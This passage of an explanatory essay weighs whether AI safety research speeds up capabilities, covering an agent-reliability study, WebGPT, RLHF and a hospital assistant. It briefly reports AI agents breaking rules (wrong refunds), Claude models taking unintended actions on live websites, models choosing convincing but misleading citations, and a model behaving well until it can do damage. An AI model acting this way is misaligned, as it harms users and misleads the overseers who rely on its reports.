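The results are better on the measures closest to harm. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine on average.

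The study has limits. After removing tasks with known errors, the researchers had only 26 customer-service tasks left, and an AI judge decided which actions broke the rules. Developers have also released stronger models since. Still, anyone who wants to give an agent more authority because its accuracy has improved should also ask for evidence of the other properties.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act with less human supervision. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful when a person approves each step but unacceptable when it acts alone. They also warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify releasing an agent too early, and that a consistent, well-calibrated agent could still pursue goals its users don't want.

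### When safety research makes models more capable

A hospital can limit how much it uses its own assistant, but researchers have much less control over how a method is used once they publish it, because anyone can build on it. If the method makes models more useful, more powerful systems may arrive sooner, along with whatever dangers they pose.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects "capabilities externalities". They accept that capability gains can improve safety. For example, an agent may cause fewer unintended consequences if it has a better model of the world, and may avoid irreversible actions if it plans further ahead. But a more intelligent model can also do more damage, so they consider the effect mixed. They recommend methods that make differential safety progress.

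They apply this to truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Raising accuracy also raises general capability, so they advise safety researchers to focus on calibration and honesty. Most work on retrieval would then not be a priority for safety researchers, even if it is useful to a hospital.

#### WebGPT

The advice would have counted against part of *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a well-known early project on retrieval. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and then had to write an answer supported by its quotations. It learned from about 6,000 examples of people doing the same thing. People also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train a second model to predict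 which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model rated highest.

People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. The share that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT, but not for plain GPT-3.

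The case for calling this alignment research rests largely on the quotations. People can't train a model to be truthful unless they can tell which answers are true, and checking a quoted source is much easier than researching each question from scratch. Retrieval therefore helped people supervise the model as well as giving it information.

Jacob Hilton, one of the WebGPT researchers, made a broader case in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Hilton proposed building language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the model could feasibly have known so. A wrong dose from the ward assistant is a negligent falsehood if the assistant has read the right dose, but may just reflect a lack of capability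 if it never had access to it. Hilton argued that building such models would give researchers practice with problems that also arise in aligning much more powerful systems, such as making failures extremely rare and supervising answers that people can't easily judge.

Hilton's post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) listed WebGPT as alignment research. One commenter considered WebGPT among the most harmful projects OpenAI had worked on, in expectation, and saw no obvious relevance to safety. The commenter feared that other developers would follow OpenAI's example, and that training models by reinforcement on the open internet would reward them for acting independently where their actions have permanent effects. Such training could also make AI much more profitable and so attract more investment. The commenter didn't think connecting GPT-3 to the web was dangerous in itself.

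Hilton had already answered some of this, saying that a project aimed purely at capability would probably have put much less emphasis on human feedback, so WebGPT wasn't simply work that someone else would have done anyway. On web access, Hilton argued that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only very heavy restrictions would help, and these would greatly hinder research. It seemed better to Hilton to discover problems while the stakes were low. The commenter replied that a leading AI company ought to accept that hindrance.

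Another participant thought the risk came mainly from making models smarter, and that a model smart enough to be dangerous online would probably be dangerous offline too. Another reader pointed out that, six months before WebGPT, Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model that could use a search engine. That weakens the claim that OpenAI started the trend, although Facebook's system seems to have done less, since it wrote search queries but didn't follow links.

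Both sides can cite later events in support. Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, as described in the previous section, and this is the kind of side effect the critic had worried about. But Anthropic judged the impact minimal, and Hilton had hoped to find such problems before they did serious harm. Neither fact shows how much WebGPT sped up the development of browsing agents.

When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it warned that citations make answers seem authoritative, and that a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that people find convincing even if they misrepresent the evidence. It had already seen early signs of this. If this happens often, the quotations stop helping people supervise the model, which removes much of the argument for calling WebGPT alignment research. In March 2026, Hilton added a note to the 2022 post, disowning many of its opinions about OpenAI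 and warning readers about misleading statements by the company's leaders. The note doesn't cover whether Hilton's view of WebGPT has changed.

#### Training on human feedback

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the broader technique behind WebGPT. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

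Christiano never thought that RLHF would be enough, because people can't always tell whether an answer is good, and a model could behave well until it had a chance to do damage. But more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also require learning from costly human judgments. Many researchers had dismissed this as impractical. Christiano wanted to show that the simple version worked, so that people could study where it failed.

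Critics argue that RLHF made chatbots more useful and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that safety researchers are a small share of the field, and that developers would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. He added that holding back useful products might backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly. In a footnote, he made a "wild" guess that this work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

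A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that estimate was far too low. They credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and put the resulting extra investment in AI capabilities at about $10 billion. Christiano attributed the success more to a free, convenient chat interface and to people not having noticed how good language models already were.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared assumptions. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano could accept that figure and estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic thought this money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other investment. If the effect grows in proportion,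 one or two weeks becomes three to ten weeks. These are guesses, but they suggest that the two disagree about days or weeks rather than years.

Whether a few weeks matter depends on what people would do with them. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. Losing four weeks would then raise it by about 0.15 points, and RLHF research would reduce the risk overall if it lowered the chance by more than that in other ways. Christiano gives several reasons to expect a benefit but doesn't estimate its size, so we can't yet compare the two effects.

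Another commenter pointed out that if, as claimed, others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived anyway too, and the early work did neither much harm nor much good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That's fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. A defender of WebGPT or RLHF can't treat the speed-up as inevitable and the safety lessons as a special contribution without explaining the difference. Hilton at least tried to explain it, by pointing to the emphasis on human feedback.

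Christiano also rejected the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. Researchers should explain which important failure their work addresses, such as a model seeming to have information that its answers leave out.

### When more capability does reduce harm

In driving, the error being counted is a crash, which is itself a harm. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles and an automated car has one. Total crashes would rise only if people travelled more than five times as far, which is unlikely because their time is limited. Software that answers questions has no such limit, so the hospital can't assume that use will stop growing before the break-even point.

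Some improvements in reliability are so large that almost no increase in use would cancel them out. In Hippocratic AI's own tests, described earlier, the main model alone made 310 times as many errors about medicines as the full telephone system. If that holds in practice, the company could make 310 times as many calls before the total number of such errors returned to its old level. Rejecting such an improvement because it also makes the product more attractive would leave patients worse off.

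Some safety methods also need capable models. A weak model can't review another system's medical log, because it wouldn't recognise a dangerous dose. Hilton expected that people would eventually need models to help supervise other models, for instance by criticising each other's answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond that plenty of other people are working on capability, so safety researchers can wait for better models and then use them. This seems right as advice on what to fund, but it still implies that the capability is useful for safety once it exists.

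They also reject the idea that every safety project must directly fix a particular failure. Making a safety feature cheaper can help too, because developers are then more likely to include it. Quoted sources are a plausible example, since they make answers easier to check. A vendor who relies on this argument should still show that somebody checks the answers.

The argument from industry spending, that safety researchers add too little to capability to matter, is probably right about most projects. But it may not apply to an unusually influential one. The critic of WebGPT guessed that the typical OpenAI researcher did about ten times as much to speed up powerful AI as researchers at comparable companies, though neither side has measured this.

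### Observations that would favour each side

Some of these disagreements are testable, at least in part:

| Question | Would favour the defenders | Would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Does a lower error rate protect patients? | Serious incidents per month fall while use grows | Serious incidents per month rise |
| Do people keep checking? | In training exercises, nurses catch as many planted errors as before | They catch fewer after the assistant improves |
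| Does reliability help wrongdoers? | Testers playing wrongdoers get no further with the new version | More of their plans would work |
| Do quoted sources help supervision? | People spot more false answers when they can see the sources | People trust false answers more because they have sources |
| Did WebGPT speed up browsing agents? | Records show other companies already building them independently | Developers say that WebGPT persuaded them to start |
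| Did RLHF speed up investment? | Chatbots trained only on good examples attract about as many customers | Customers reject them in favour of chatbots trained with RLHF |

The questions about WebGPT and RLHF are the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Early evidence on RLHF was suggestive at best. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly enough to seem commercially unviable and apparently had not had the same training, but the claim about its training was an outsider's guess.

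The hospital can answer its own questions much sooner. It could raise the assistant's workload in steps, to 2,000 questions a day and then 4,000, and count uncaught errors and serious incidents at each step. It should compare these counts with those for the staff who did the same work before. The hospital should add any new permission, such as ordering drugs, in a separate step. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether extra harm came from more use or more authority.
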